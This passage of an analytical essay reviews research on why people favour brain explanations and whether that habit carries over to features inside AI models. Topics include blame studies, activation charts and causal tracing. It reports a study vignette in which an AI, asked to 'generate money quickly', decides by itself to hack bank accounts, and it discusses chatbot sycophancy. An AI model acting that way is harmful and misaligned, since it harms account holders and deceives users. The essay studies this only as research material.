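The appeal of neuroscience probably doesn't explain brain primacy by itself, because both statements in the xenomelia surveys mentioned the brain. If the word "brain" made a statement more attractive, it should have helped both. To explain the preference, the brain would have to be more attractive as a cause than as an effect, and the experiments on neuroscience's appeal did not compare the two. Those experiments also often supplied the cause. The sentence about the frontal lobes said that the curse happens "because of" them, so a participant could accept it without inferring a cause from a correlation.

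### Intuitive dualism

The psychologist Iris Berent thinks people separate mind and body without being taught to. *Are You a Closet Dualist?* (Berent and Sansiveri, 2025) describes the theory, which builds on work by Paul Bloom. People expect solid objects to move only when something touches them, but they also expect other people to act on their beliefs and desires. These expectations conflict when a hand, which is a solid object, reaches for a cup of coffee because the person wants it. To resolve the conflict, people may come to think of the mind as something that physical rules do not cover.

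Sandoboe and Berent (2021), in *The seductive allure of the brain*, suggest that lay people like brain explanations of behaviour because they remove an uncomfortable puzzle. If the mind is immaterial, it is hard to see how a thought could move a body. It is easier to see how a brain could, because both are physical.

If the theory is right, people should find brain evidence most attractive for states that seem least physical. In Scientific American's *People Love the Brain for the Wrong Reasons*, Berent describes experiments in which people read about a condition that clinicians diagnosed either from behaviour or by monitoring the brain. People preferred the brain test when the condition affected thoughts, but the preference was much weaker when it affected sensations and the patient's eye movements or brain activity revealed the distraction. Berent's explanation is that people connect seeing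 and hearing with particular parts of the body, but thoughts seem to have no location. General admiration for brain scans would not explain this difference so easily, since both conditions involved a brain test.

Berent and Sansiveri tested the underlying idea with a fast sorting task. In the first of five experiments, 32 undergraduates saw words such as "hand", "belief", "chair" and "water" and decided whether each belonged to either of two labels on the screen. They recognised body words faster and more accurately when the other label was "object" than when it was "stuff". For mind words, the choice of label made no difference. In later experiments people, including those who said they rejected dualism, responded better to mind words when the other label was "airy" than when it was "solid". The results suggest that the association can survive a conscious belief to the contrary. But participants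 never judged whether one thing produced another, so the results provide little evidence about how people judge causes.

Berent also argues that if dualism comes from inferring what other people are thinking, people who do this less should be less dualist. Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (2022) reports that autistic people in a study by Berent and Rachel Theodore were more likely than others to see mind and body as one. The result fits the theory, but the groups could have differed in other ways, such as how literally they read the questions.

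Intuitive dualism explains why people prefer the brain as a cause of behaviour better than it explains why they prefer it as a cause of feelings. When a brain moves an arm, the cause and the effect are both physical. But body integrity dysphoria involves a feeling about a limb, and a strict dualist should find it as puzzling for a brain to cause a feeling as for a feeling to change a brain, since both link the physical and the mental. Something else would have to explain why readers favoured the brain. The weak correlation between popular dualism and the asymmetry also suggests that dualism is at most part of the explanation.

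### A preference for lower-level explanations

People may like brain explanations because they like explanations in terms of smaller parts or more basic processes. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*. They ranked six fields from top to bottom: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. They then added irrelevant information from the field below to explanations of findings in each field. One finding was that male lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby. Some participants read an explanation within biology, and others read one that added that aggressive behaviour goes with raised testosterone. For physics, which has no field below it, the added information was about smaller particles or more fundamental forces.

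The 259 participants rated explanations from −3 to 3. Explanations with lower-level information averaged 1.26, and those without it averaged 1.04. Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, so quality affected ratings far more than lower-level information did. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that people have a general preference for lower-level explanations.

Their results for the separate fields support this less clearly. The effect was largest in psychology, where the added information was about the brain, and was statistically significant only there. It was marginal in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. In social science, explanations that added psychology were rated lower on average (0.90) than those that did not (1.13). Participants had a low opinion of psychology compared with neuroscience, which they ranked above even physics for rigour, difficulty and prestige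 combined. That could explain why adding neuroscience raised ratings and adding psychology did not, even if participants had no preference for explanations that refer to smaller parts.

In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) gave 82 people research questions without explanations and asked which methods would help answer them, from analysing atomic structure to analysing statistics about society. People mostly chose methods from the same field or the one just below it, and were especially likely to choose neural activity for questions about psychology. So people do not seem to think the lowest level is always best, and much of their preference for the field just below may be sensible, since chemistry often helps explain biology.

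More recently, three preregistered online experiments in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) failed to reproduce the general effect. The effect of irrelevant neuroscience has replicated much more reliably. Together with the strong result for psychology, this suggests that the appeal has more to do with brains, or with the prestige of neuroscience, than with lower-level explanations in general.

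Training may help people judge such explanations, but the evidence is mixed. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) describes a study of 580 people with graduate training in science or philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that the experts in that study rated good explanations at 1.53 on average and bad ones at −0.66, a wider gap than lay people usually show. But in Väth and colleagues' own study, people with more expertise were no better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Some senior neuroscientists gave high ratings to explanations that only repeated the finding.

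### What each explanation predicts for AI

None of these experiments involved AI models. The predictions below are inferences from the theories, and the researchers did not make them.

| Explanation | When readers should favour the feature as the cause | What an experiment could vary |
|---|---|---|
| A belief learned about brains | Mainly when the text describes the network in brain terms | "Artificial neurons" or "numbers in a program" |
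| Intuitive dualism | Only when they credit the model with a mind | A chatbot with a personality or a tool that completes text |
| A preference for lower levels | Whenever the feature appears as a smaller part of the system | A part inside the model or a setting that applies to the whole model |
| The appeal of irrelevant technical detail | When the text already offers the feature as an explanation | The same text with or without a technical sentence that explains nothing |

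The belief about brains would be hard to avoid in ordinary reporting, because "neural network" is the standard name for these systems. Comparing a feature to a brain region that "lights up" would be another reminder of brains. But brain terms may not be enough, because neurodualism is a belief about how brains affect minds. Readers might also have to see the flattery as mental, not just as a string of words.

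Intuitive dualism makes the more surprising prediction that crediting a chatbot with a mind should make the feature more attractive as a cause. Someone who thinks the chatbot wants to please them faces the question of how a wish could produce text, and a feature inside the network offers a physical answer. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a machine has no such puzzle, because a machine's parts produce its output. That person may still say that the feature causes the flattery, but from ordinary knowledge of machines. However, crediting the chatbot with a mind also provides a rival explanation, since the reader can now say that it flatters because it wants to be liked. An experiment would have to measure both effects, because they could cancel out and look like no effect. Whether people credit AI systems with minds is a separate question.

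Berent and Sansiveri also cite research in which educated Western adults considered depression more likely to be innate and unchangeable if a brain measure revealed it than if a behavioural test did. If people interpret findings about AI models in the same way, a report that researchers had found flattery inside a model might make the flattery seem built in and permanent. That would be a mistake, because finding a pattern inside a model often lets researchers try to change it.

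A general preference for lower-level explanations would apply to a network however it was described, and also to an engine. Carry-over would then be real, but it would come from that general preference and not from anything specific to brains. The study of research methods suggests a further test. If people prefer to go down one level at a time, they should find a feature a better explanation of a chatbot's flattery than electrical currents in the computer's chips, even though the currents are more basic. Given the failed replications, a general preference for lower levels is currently the weakest reason to expect carry-over.

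Technical detail could make an explanation feel complete when it contains little information. Until someone steers or removes the feature, "the model flatters because its flattery feature is active" adds little to "the model flatters." The 2008 experiments suggest that technical detail would help circular explanations like this one most, although Väth and colleagues found no reliable difference in how much it helped good and bad explanations. To find out whether readers also took the feature to be a cause, researchers would need to ask them what would happen to the flattery if someone switched the feature off. A reader who found the explanation satisfying but expected no change would not have taken the feature to be a cause.

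## What people name as the cause when an AI system misbehaves

Readers who learn that a feature is active when a chatbot flatters might see the chatbot's maker or user as the cause, rather than the feature. A human brain has no manufacturer, but a company built the chatbot, chose its training data and decided how to reward it, and a user typed the prompt. A reader could easily conclude that the company taught the chatbot to please its customers and that the feature is just a by-product. If most people think this way, the habit of reading brain findings as causes would carry over to AI models weakly or not at all. Studies of how people explain AI errors and assign blame for them give this objection some support, though people often name the AI system and not its maker.

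### Who caused the bank hack?

The most detailed evidence comes from Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They gave people in the UK and the US short stories about an AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In the basic story, a user asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself that hacking is the best way. Fifty people rated how far each party caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 80.4 for the AI and 42.2 for the user.

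Later studies changed who made which decision and, in some versions, added the company that developed the AI.

| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | not in story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | not in story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48.0 | 78.1 | not in story |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored test results | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
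| AI chooses to hack, developer skipped proper tests | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |

People mostly rated whoever decided to hack as the main cause. That was Brown when he ordered the hacking, although the AI carried it out, and the AI when it chose the method. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference.

People also held humans to a different standard. In one study, the AI gave the instructions and Brown, the human, did the hacking. When the AI asked only for money and Brown chose to hack, people rated Brown 92.7 and the AI 27.4, a wider gap than when the AI had made the same choice. When the AI ordered the hack and Brown obeyed, they rated Brown 84.4 and the AI 56.3. So people rated the human higher whether he gave the criminal order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to depart from its instructions.

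The ratings people gave the developer are the best support for the objection. The developer didn't want the hack or take part in it in either story, yet its ratings were about as high as those for whoever had chosen to hack.

However, they did not treat the developer as the cause instead of the AI. When the AI chose to hack, its rating was 73.3 with a developer in the story and 79.5 without one, which was not a significant difference. Brown's rating fell from 50.9 to 38.1 when the developer was included, even though the new story added that he had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. People seem to have counted both the AI and its developer as causes, and the user as less of one. This comparison is less secure than those within a single study, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately and the stories differed in other details. The developer was also careless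 in both stories. A fairer test of the objection would include a developer who had done nothing wrong, since a typical report about a model's features does not describe the company as negligent.

Carro and Lagnado also asked how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution. When Brown ordered the hack, people gave almost the same answer for him (24.0) as for the AI (21.8), so they thought the losses depended about equally on both. Yet they rated Brown 20 points higher as a cause, so their causal ratings reflected more than how likely they thought the losses would have been without each party.

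This matters for interpretability because ablation tests only what would have happened without the feature. A reader could accept that removing a feature would stop the flattery and still rate the feature low as a cause, because a feature doesn't decide anything. If the only question in an experiment were "how much did the feature cause this?", the experiment could miss a reader's belief that the flattery depends on the feature.

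Carro and Lagnado's explanation is that people treat the middle link in a chain as a mechanism that passes on earlier influences when it works predictably, but as a cause in its own right when it can act on its own. This would support the objection if it applied to features. A feature sits between the prompt and the reply, and few people would think that a pattern of numbers can act on its own, so they might trace the flattery back to the prompt or the training. But a headline about a feature that "controls" the model could make it sound less like a passive link.

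### Where blame goes when the AI cannot take it

If people think the company is the real cause of what an AI does, they should blame the company when they can no longer blame the AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 199 Americans who acted as jurors. Each judged two of four cases of accidental harm, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that offered the system (the deployer).

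Only 36% of the jurors gave the AI any fault in either case. The rest assigned all of it to people and companies, as the objection predicts. Those who did blame the AI disagreed about how separate it was from its deployer. One gave the AI 20% of the fault for repeating confidential text but added that "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". Another gave the AI 65% for deleting the data, reasoning that the company had not been directly involved.

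Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 judgements, and in 73% of these they moved at least part of the AI's share of the fault to the victim or the user rather than to the deployer.

That figure understates how obvious a choice the deployer was. Suppose a juror had given the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One juror with these numbers moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, which then had 55%. Another raised everyone's share in proportion, to 12%, 47% and 41%. This counts towards the 73%, but the juror may only have been making the numbers add up to 100. A third gave the victim 25%, the user 45% and the deployer 30%, less than it had before. If proportional increases don't count, the share of judgements that moved fault to the victim or user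 falls to 27%. That is still enough to show that some people who blame an AI do not see its deployer as the one who answers for it.

Legal fault differs from causation. The jurors had learned to consider whether each party was careless and could have foreseen the harm, as well as whether the harm would have happened without that party's actions. They could think a company's training of the AI caused the error and still find the company had taken reasonable care.

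In more everyday cases, people tend to hold the AI least responsible. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked 815 Americans to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least (3). The average ranks were about 1.8 for the user, 2.0 for the developer or deployer and 2.2 for the AI. Users may have come first because many of the scenarios involved someone, such as a student doing maths homework, who relied on a wrong answer without checking it. In Carro and Lagnado's basic story, by contrast, the user did not know what the AI would do. Unwanted flattery is closer to that story, because the user did not ask for it.

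### How students explain wrong answers

Studies of blame give people a list of people or things that might be at fault. Open questions are a better way to find out what comes to mind, and two groups of researchers have asked students such questions.

In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) asked 162 students in a first-year computing course in Finland why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. Only 13% named the training data. Some thought the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated an English result into Finnish.

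The students then trained very small language models in a web browser for homework. They chose the training text, which could be children's stories or Shakespeare, and watched the output change from random characters into more coherent writing. When they answered the same question again, 38% named the training data, often saying there was too little of it or that training had been too short. Mentions of misconceptions such as the failed web search fell from 37 to 10.

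The low starting figure weakens the objection. A model's training history can only draw attention away from its features if people think of that history, and most of these students did not at first, although they were studying computing. The increase shows that people can learn to think of it, just as readers who know that pianists practise favour practice over the brain as the cause. But Pope and Tedre describe no control group, and the homework told students to choose datasets, so some may have worked out which answer their teachers wanted. The small models also failed for an obvious reason, and training data may come to mind less easily when a fluent commercial chatbot flatters someone.

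Older students gave a different main answer in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026), which surveyed 63 final-year computer engineering students in the United Arab Emirates. Of the 52 who answered a question about why language models "hallucinate", or state false things as if they were true, most pointed to the way the model generates text. Others mentioned training data, poor prompts or the model's lack of understanding, and some imagined that the model looks up answers in a database and invents something when it finds nothing.

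When students can name any cause, many name something about how the model works, and not all of them point to its maker instead. But "it generates text by predicting words" explains every output in the same way, whereas a flattery feature is supposed to explain why the model flatters only some of the time. A student who gives the general answer might welcome the specific one as a missing detail, or might think the question is already answered.

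In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) describes two popular views that could lead people to settle on a cause too early, that a model is "just autocomplete" and that it is a kind of mind. Someone with the first view might trace a model's flattery to the text it learned from, while someone with the second might say that the model wants to please. Neither explanation needs an internal feature. Lin points out that experts can hold such views alongside their technical knowledge, so evaluators may hold them too.

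### Describing the model as a machine or a companion

How people describe a model can affect how much of a mind others see in it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 470 participants in four groups. Three groups each watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as either machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched nothing. All participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

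People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. The difference came from ratings of thought and emotion, while nobody was much inclined to believe that language models have bodily experiences such as tiredness. A second study, conducted nine months later with 604 people, found the same effect.

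The machine video explained the mechanism that lets a model produce text, but it did not change how much of a mind people saw. In the second study, though, people who had watched it were less likely to rely on a model's answers when those answers contradicted themselves. A mechanical explanation can therefore make people more careful without changing whether they think the model has a mind. A report about a feature might work the same way, and readers might accept the feature as a mechanism but still believe that the chatbot wants to be liked.

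Intuitive dualism predicts that people who see a mind in a chatbot will be more inclined to see a feature as the cause of its behaviour. Researchers could test this by showing people either the companion video or the machine video before telling them about the flattery feature. The videos changed mind ratings by only about a third of a point, so the study would need many participants to detect any effect on causal judgements.

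Wording alone seems to have less influence, at least on judgements of responsibility. Hou and colleagues had people read seven or eight pages that described language models or recommendation systems in either human-like or neutral terms. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked three parties by how responsible they were for AI errors. For each party, the data were six to seven times more likely if the wording had no effect than if it had one.

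Participants could be persuaded on some points, since a separate group who read about the dangers of AI became more negative about its effect on society. But there was no clear sign that the reading changed whom they held responsible. These judgements may be hard to shift with half an hour of reading, though months of headlines about what chatbots "want" could have an effect.

Hou and colleagues did not measure whether their texts made people see more of a mind, and Chen and colleagues did not ask about responsibility. The evidence is mixed on whether seeing a mind in an AI is related to blaming it. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the case (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero). Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo in which people who saw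 a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable. So an experiment on features should measure mind attribution directly rather than assume that human-like wording produces it.

### None of these people saw a feature

A defender of carry-over can reply that the studies never showed anyone a finding about a model's internals. People asked who caused a car crash will name a driver and probably not the brake pads, but they may readily accept the pads as a cause if a mechanic reports that they were worn.

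Carro and Lagnado's participants could rate only the parties that the researchers listed. They also explained their ratings in their own words, but the scheme for sorting those explanations had no category for a model's internals or its training. Their silence about features is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to one.

Likewise, in the research on brains, Carmon and colleagues did not ask people what they thought caused body integrity dysphoria before showing them the scatter plot. Some readers might have suggested a childhood experience or the internet, then found the brain a more plausible cause once they saw brain data. People can favour an internal cause when someone presents it to them, even if they didn't think of it themselves.

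Naming the company or the training data also doesn't rule out the feature as a cause. Training produces the feature, and the feature may then produce the flattery, just as someone can believe that a bereavement caused a depression by changing the brain. People's answers would support the objection only if they named the training and also doubted that the feature matters.

One of Carro and Lagnado's studies did mention parts of the AI. Participants read that the system consisted of a language model, which planned the hack, and a tool, which carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, they rated the tool 78.4, the language model 68.7 and the user only 25.0, compared with 50.9 for the user in the version that treated the AI as a single thing. Reading about the parts may have drawn attention away from the human, which is the reverse of what the objection predicts. But the two groups were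 recruited separately, and participants were told what each part did, so they did not have to infer a cause from a correlation. When the user had ordered the hack, dividing the AI into parts made little difference.

Researchers could turn the bank story into a direct test. Some readers would learn that investigators had found an internal pattern that was active just before the AI chose to hack, and others would not. Everyone would rate the AI, the user, the developer and the training data as causes. Those told about the pattern would also rate it and say whether the hack would have happened without it. If they rated the pattern highly but rated the developer and the training data the same as the other group did, they would be treating the pattern as an additional cause. If they rated the developer and the training data lower than the other group did, learning about a correlation inside the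 model would have made the developer seem less of a cause, even though the correlation is not evidence about what the developer did.

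## Chatbot designers shown a model's activations

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 members of the public in the US to design a chatbot that gives emotional support. About half saw a chart of their chatbot's likely personality, which the researchers' software calculated from the model's activations. This group trusted their chatbots slightly more than the others did, but they designed much the same chatbots and felt no better able to predict what theirs would do.

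Participants designed the chatbot by writing its system prompt. They then predicted its traits on scales such as sycophantic to honest, and said how much they trusted it. Next, 42 saw the chart and the other 38 saw a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with the chatbot and could change the prompt. Afterwards they answered more questions and said again how much they trusted it.

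### From a prompt to a score

The chart covered eight scales, including empathetic to unempathetic and hallucinatory to truthful. To build the empathy scale, the researchers had an Anthropic model write five pairs of opposite system prompts. One pair contrasted "compassion and genuine care" with detachment and a focus on facts. The same model wrote 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job. A small Llama model then replied to each situation under each of the ten prompts, producing 400 replies. An OpenAI model rated how empathetic each reply was, and the researchers dropped replies that did not fit their prompt, such as a warm reply to the detached prompt.

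As the Anthropic team had done for flattery, the researchers then took the difference between the two sides' activations, averaged first over each remaining reply and then over all the replies on each side:

v = (mean activations for empathetic replies) − (mean activations for unempathetic replies)

To score a participant's chatbot, the software ran the system prompt through the model, took the activations *a* at the prompt's last token and projected them onto this direction:

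s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of *v*. If *v* is (3, 4) and *a* is (2, 1), the dot product is 10, ‖v‖ is 5 and the score is 2. Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Activations that point the opposite way from *v* give a negative score.

Finally, the software divided positive scores by the highest score the researchers had obtained from prompts written to be as empathetic as possible. If that highest score was 4, the chart would show this chatbot as 50% empathetic and 0% unempathetic.

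Each number on the chart is therefore a probe reading from before the conversation began, and the participant's prompt could have caused both the reading and the model's replies. Karny and colleagues did not steer the model to check this.

### A fragile gain in trust

| Measure | List of definitions | Chart | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.60 | .042 |
| Chatbot has the desired character (1–7) | 5.97 | 6.21 | .315 |
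| Number of different system prompts | 1.58 | 1.64 | .783 |
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 9.13 | 8.19 | .452 |

The difference in trust was a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). The two groups' final chatbots had similar scores on every trait, and people who had seen the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. But they rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again.

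The trust result was one of ten comparisons between the groups' questionnaire answers, and the only one with a p-value below .05. If the chart had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, at least one p-value would fall below .05 about 40% of the time. Three comparisons used answers given before the chart appeared. Leaving those out lowers the figure to about 30%, which is still high.

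The chart group also seems to have trusted their chatbots more from the start. The reported test statistics imply a gap of about 0.29 standard deviations before anyone saw the chart, compared with 0.46 at the end. Karny and colleagues treat the groups as equal at the start because the initial gap was not statistically significant, but that gap could account for much of the final one. The change in each person's trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437).

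### What participants may have made of the chart

Karny and colleagues did not ask participants what caused the chatbot's behaviour. Participants could have thought that a pattern in the network would make the chatbot kind, or that the chart just summarised the prompt, like a personality quiz result. They may also not have known where the numbers came from. The paper describes a button labelled "Check Persona", a pop-up on how to read the chart and a "percentage of activation" for each trait, but not what the researchers told participants about the network.

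One participant's comment comes close to a causal reading. This person had asked for honesty in the prompt, noticed that the chart "indicated that it wasn't prioritized" and then received false information from the chatbot. They seem to have taken the chart as a guide to the chatbot's priorities and the false information as confirmation. It is unclear whether they thought the measured pattern caused the falsehood.

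Even if the chart raised trust, its neural content may not be the reason. Irrelevant neuroscience can make an explanation more appealing, and a chart of neural activations might have a similar effect. But the chart was also colourful and interactive, with the participant's chosen avatar in the middle, while the other group saw only a list of definitions. An equally attractive chart based on something else might have raised trust just as much. The good news in the chart, a score of zero for "toxic", might also have raised trust.

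Researchers could separate these explanations by showing all participants the same chart, telling half that the numbers came from the network's activations and half that a program had estimated them from the wording of the prompt. They could then ask participants whether the chatbot's replies would change if an engineer suppressed the measured pattern but left the prompt alone.

People who hear about the research in the news are more likely to come across a comparison with brains. In an interview for MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn called the tool "something like a brain scan for AI", though he added that AI does not have a human brain.

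### Did people misjudge the chatbot or the score?

All 80 participants made predictions before anyone saw a chart. The study's other main finding is that these predictions differed significantly from the activation scores on 11 of the 15 trait labels that the researchers could analyse. Karny and colleagues conclude that people are poor at anticipating how their chatbots will behave, and Pataranutaporn told MIT that participants "incorrectly predicted its personality". But the researchers compared the predictions with the activation scores, not with the chatbots' replies, and treated every difference as the participant's mistake.

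Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn changed their wording between versions in a way that makes this step harder to notice. In the 2025 abstract, they write that they "predict chatbot behaviors" from the activations, which leaves open whether the predictions are right. In the abstract of the conference version (2026), they write that they "quantify a chatbot's personality", as if the score were the personality itself.

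To test the scores, the researchers had a language model write 25 system prompts for each trait, five at each of five requested strengths, and checked how closely the scores followed the requested strength. On five of the eight scales, the requested strength accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores. The figure was about 56% for both sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. So most of the scores are a fairly good guide to what a prompt asks for. But a chatbot may not do what its prompt asks, and a score that only counted the warm words in a prompt might pass the same test.

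The scores may also reflect behaviour, since Anthropic's early readings predicted traits in other models. But the errors that Karny and colleagues report depend heavily on their weakest scales. They found that people overestimated four desirable traits (empathy, encouragement, factuality and honesty) and underestimated sycophancy. Only the empathy result comes from a scale that did well in the test.

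The predictions and the scores also used different units. When a participant rated a chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy, the researchers converted that impression to 0.8, but a measured score of 0.8 meant 80% of the highest score among their own test prompts. The researchers also noticed that shorter prompts got more extreme scores even when the meaning was the same. If a short prompt set the top of the scale, a participant's longer prompt could get a modest score however empathetic the chatbot was, and the participant would seem too optimistic.

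Participants did much better at predicting which chatbots would score higher than others. Their predictions correlated with the scores on all 15 labels, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. The predictions and scores differed mainly in level, and Karny and colleagues accept that converting the ratings may have exaggerated this difference. The researchers saved every conversation, so independent readers could still rate the replies to find out whether the predictions or the activation scores were more accurate.

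### The kind chatbot with a low empathy score

A later experiment shows the same problem more clearly. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people chat with ready-made chatbots. Some saw no chart, some saw a fixed chart based on the system prompt, and others saw a chart that changed after every message. They then rated the chatbot on six traits, and the researchers measured how far each rating was from the average activation score during the conversation. Ratings were closer to these scores among people who saw a chart than among those who did not (d = −0.36), and closer with the changing chart than with the fixed one (d = −0.32).

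The researchers argue that participants cannot simply have read the answer off the chart, because they had to judge the whole conversation rather than a single moment. But the changing chart displayed the scores that went into the average. With some effort, participants could have kept track of these scores without understanding the chatbot. People who followed the scores would have counted as more accurate even if the scores had been wrong.

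One participant, P224, asked a chatbot for advice on making friends and getting work as an audiobook narrator. P224 ignored the chart, explaining, "I can read how the AI responded", and gave the chatbot the highest possible empathy rating. The researchers agree that the replies seemed supportive, but they counted the rating as a large error because the activation score for empathy was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1.

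Karny and colleagues defend using activations by pointing out that a reply may not show what led to it. For example, a user's bias might sway a model's reply without any sign in the text. That is a good reason to look inside a model for sycophancy, but it is less convincing for empathy, because someone who calls a chatbot empathetic is probably describing how it responds to them.

The conversation's topic may explain P224's low empathy score. Of the prompts used to find the empathy direction, the unempathetic ones told the model to focus "only on facts". The direction might therefore partly separate factual talk from emotional talk, in which case the topic would have lowered P224's score even though the replies were kind. The researchers describe three conversations with mostly or always negative empathy scores, and all three dealt with practical matters, such as retirement savings or finding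 work. Three conversations are too few to establish this, and in one of them the participant also found the chatbot "robotic and uncaring", so the score sometimes matches the replies.

In this experiment, the requested strength accounted for at least 90% of the variation in scores on every scale. Three people who checked a tenth of the test prompts mostly agreed with the requested strengths, but they too rated the prompts, not the replies.

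In this experiment, trust rose by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale among people who saw no chart (p = .014) but did not rise significantly among those who saw one, the opposite of the earlier pattern. This does not show that charts hold trust down, because a significant change in only one group does not mean that the groups differ. The tasks also differed, as these participants had not designed the chatbots. Together, the two experiments give no consistent evidence that seeing a model's activations makes people trust it more.

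### Trust and accuracy in other experiments

Other kinds of explanation have raised trust more clearly. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of how AI systems had reached decisions, with and without a written explanation from a language model. The written explanation raised trust by 0.26 points and the feeling of understanding by 0.35, both on five-point scales. The researchers did not test whether people actually understood more. Their analysis links the gain in trust to the feeling of understanding, whereas the chatbot designers reported more trust without feeling any better at predicting their chatbots.

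People may also trust a system more just because it comes with an explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which people took explanations as "a general signal of competence" and did not judge each one on its content. A chart of activations could raise trust in the same way, even if the reader does not believe that the activations cause anything.

Researchers can only tell whether extra trust in an AI is deserved if they know whether its answers are right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used science and maths problems that most participants could not solve. Each participant saw eight answers from an AI, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. Each group had 25 people.

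| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose a little because they accepted many more of the right answers and only slightly more of the wrong ones. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance, and the main text reports no significance tests. The results fit the idea that explanations can persuade people more than they inform them, but do not establish it.

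Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written after the answer was produced. They said yes for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, the text the answering model wrote while working on the problem. The traces may have been harder to follow, but people can evidently feel that they understand how an AI produced an answer after reading a text that played no part in producing it. The high helpfulness rating for the activation chart is therefore weak evidence that the chart helped anyone understand their chatbot.

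Lincroft and colleagues found a similar gap between felt and actual understanding among people who worked directly with a model's activations. These participants answered 57% of questions about language models correctly, compared with 67% for those who used a tool that explains a model's architecture, but rated their own understanding slightly higher (3.45 out of 5, compared with 3.30). Neither difference was statistically significant.

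Explanations can also make people rely more on an AI when they are right to do so. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI. One group saw the ranges of house features, such as floor area, that would have led the AI to a different prediction. This group made better estimates than people who saw no explanation, and later chose to rely on the AI more often. That was generally sensible, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But none of the explanations tested, including these ranges, made people better at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house.

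## Locating and editing a fact: what intervention on a network can settle

Researchers who intervene on a network can still infer too much from the result. In 2022, one team traced a language model's recall of facts to its middle layers and rewrote facts by editing one of those layers. In 2023, another team found that the layer to which a particular fact was traced barely predicted which layer was best to edit to change that fact. Both teams altered networks directly, so they had much stronger evidence than the correlations that headlines typically report.

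### Tracing a fact to a layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where a model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", OpenAI's GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". The team looked for the activations that carry this fact, and then for the weights that store it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and unlike activations, they stay the same from one prompt to the next.

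Their method, causal tracing, compares three kinds of run. In the first, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they add the noise again but put back one activation from the normal run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries information the answer depends on. Repeating the third run for every layer and token produces a map of where restoring an activation brings back the answer.

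The size of the effect can be expressed as a fraction:

tracing effect = (P(restored) − P(noisy)) / (P(normal) − P(noisy))

Here P is the probability of the right answer in each run. In one example about the Space Needle, noise lowered it from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring an activation raised it to 46.2% (an invented figure), the effect would be 0.5.

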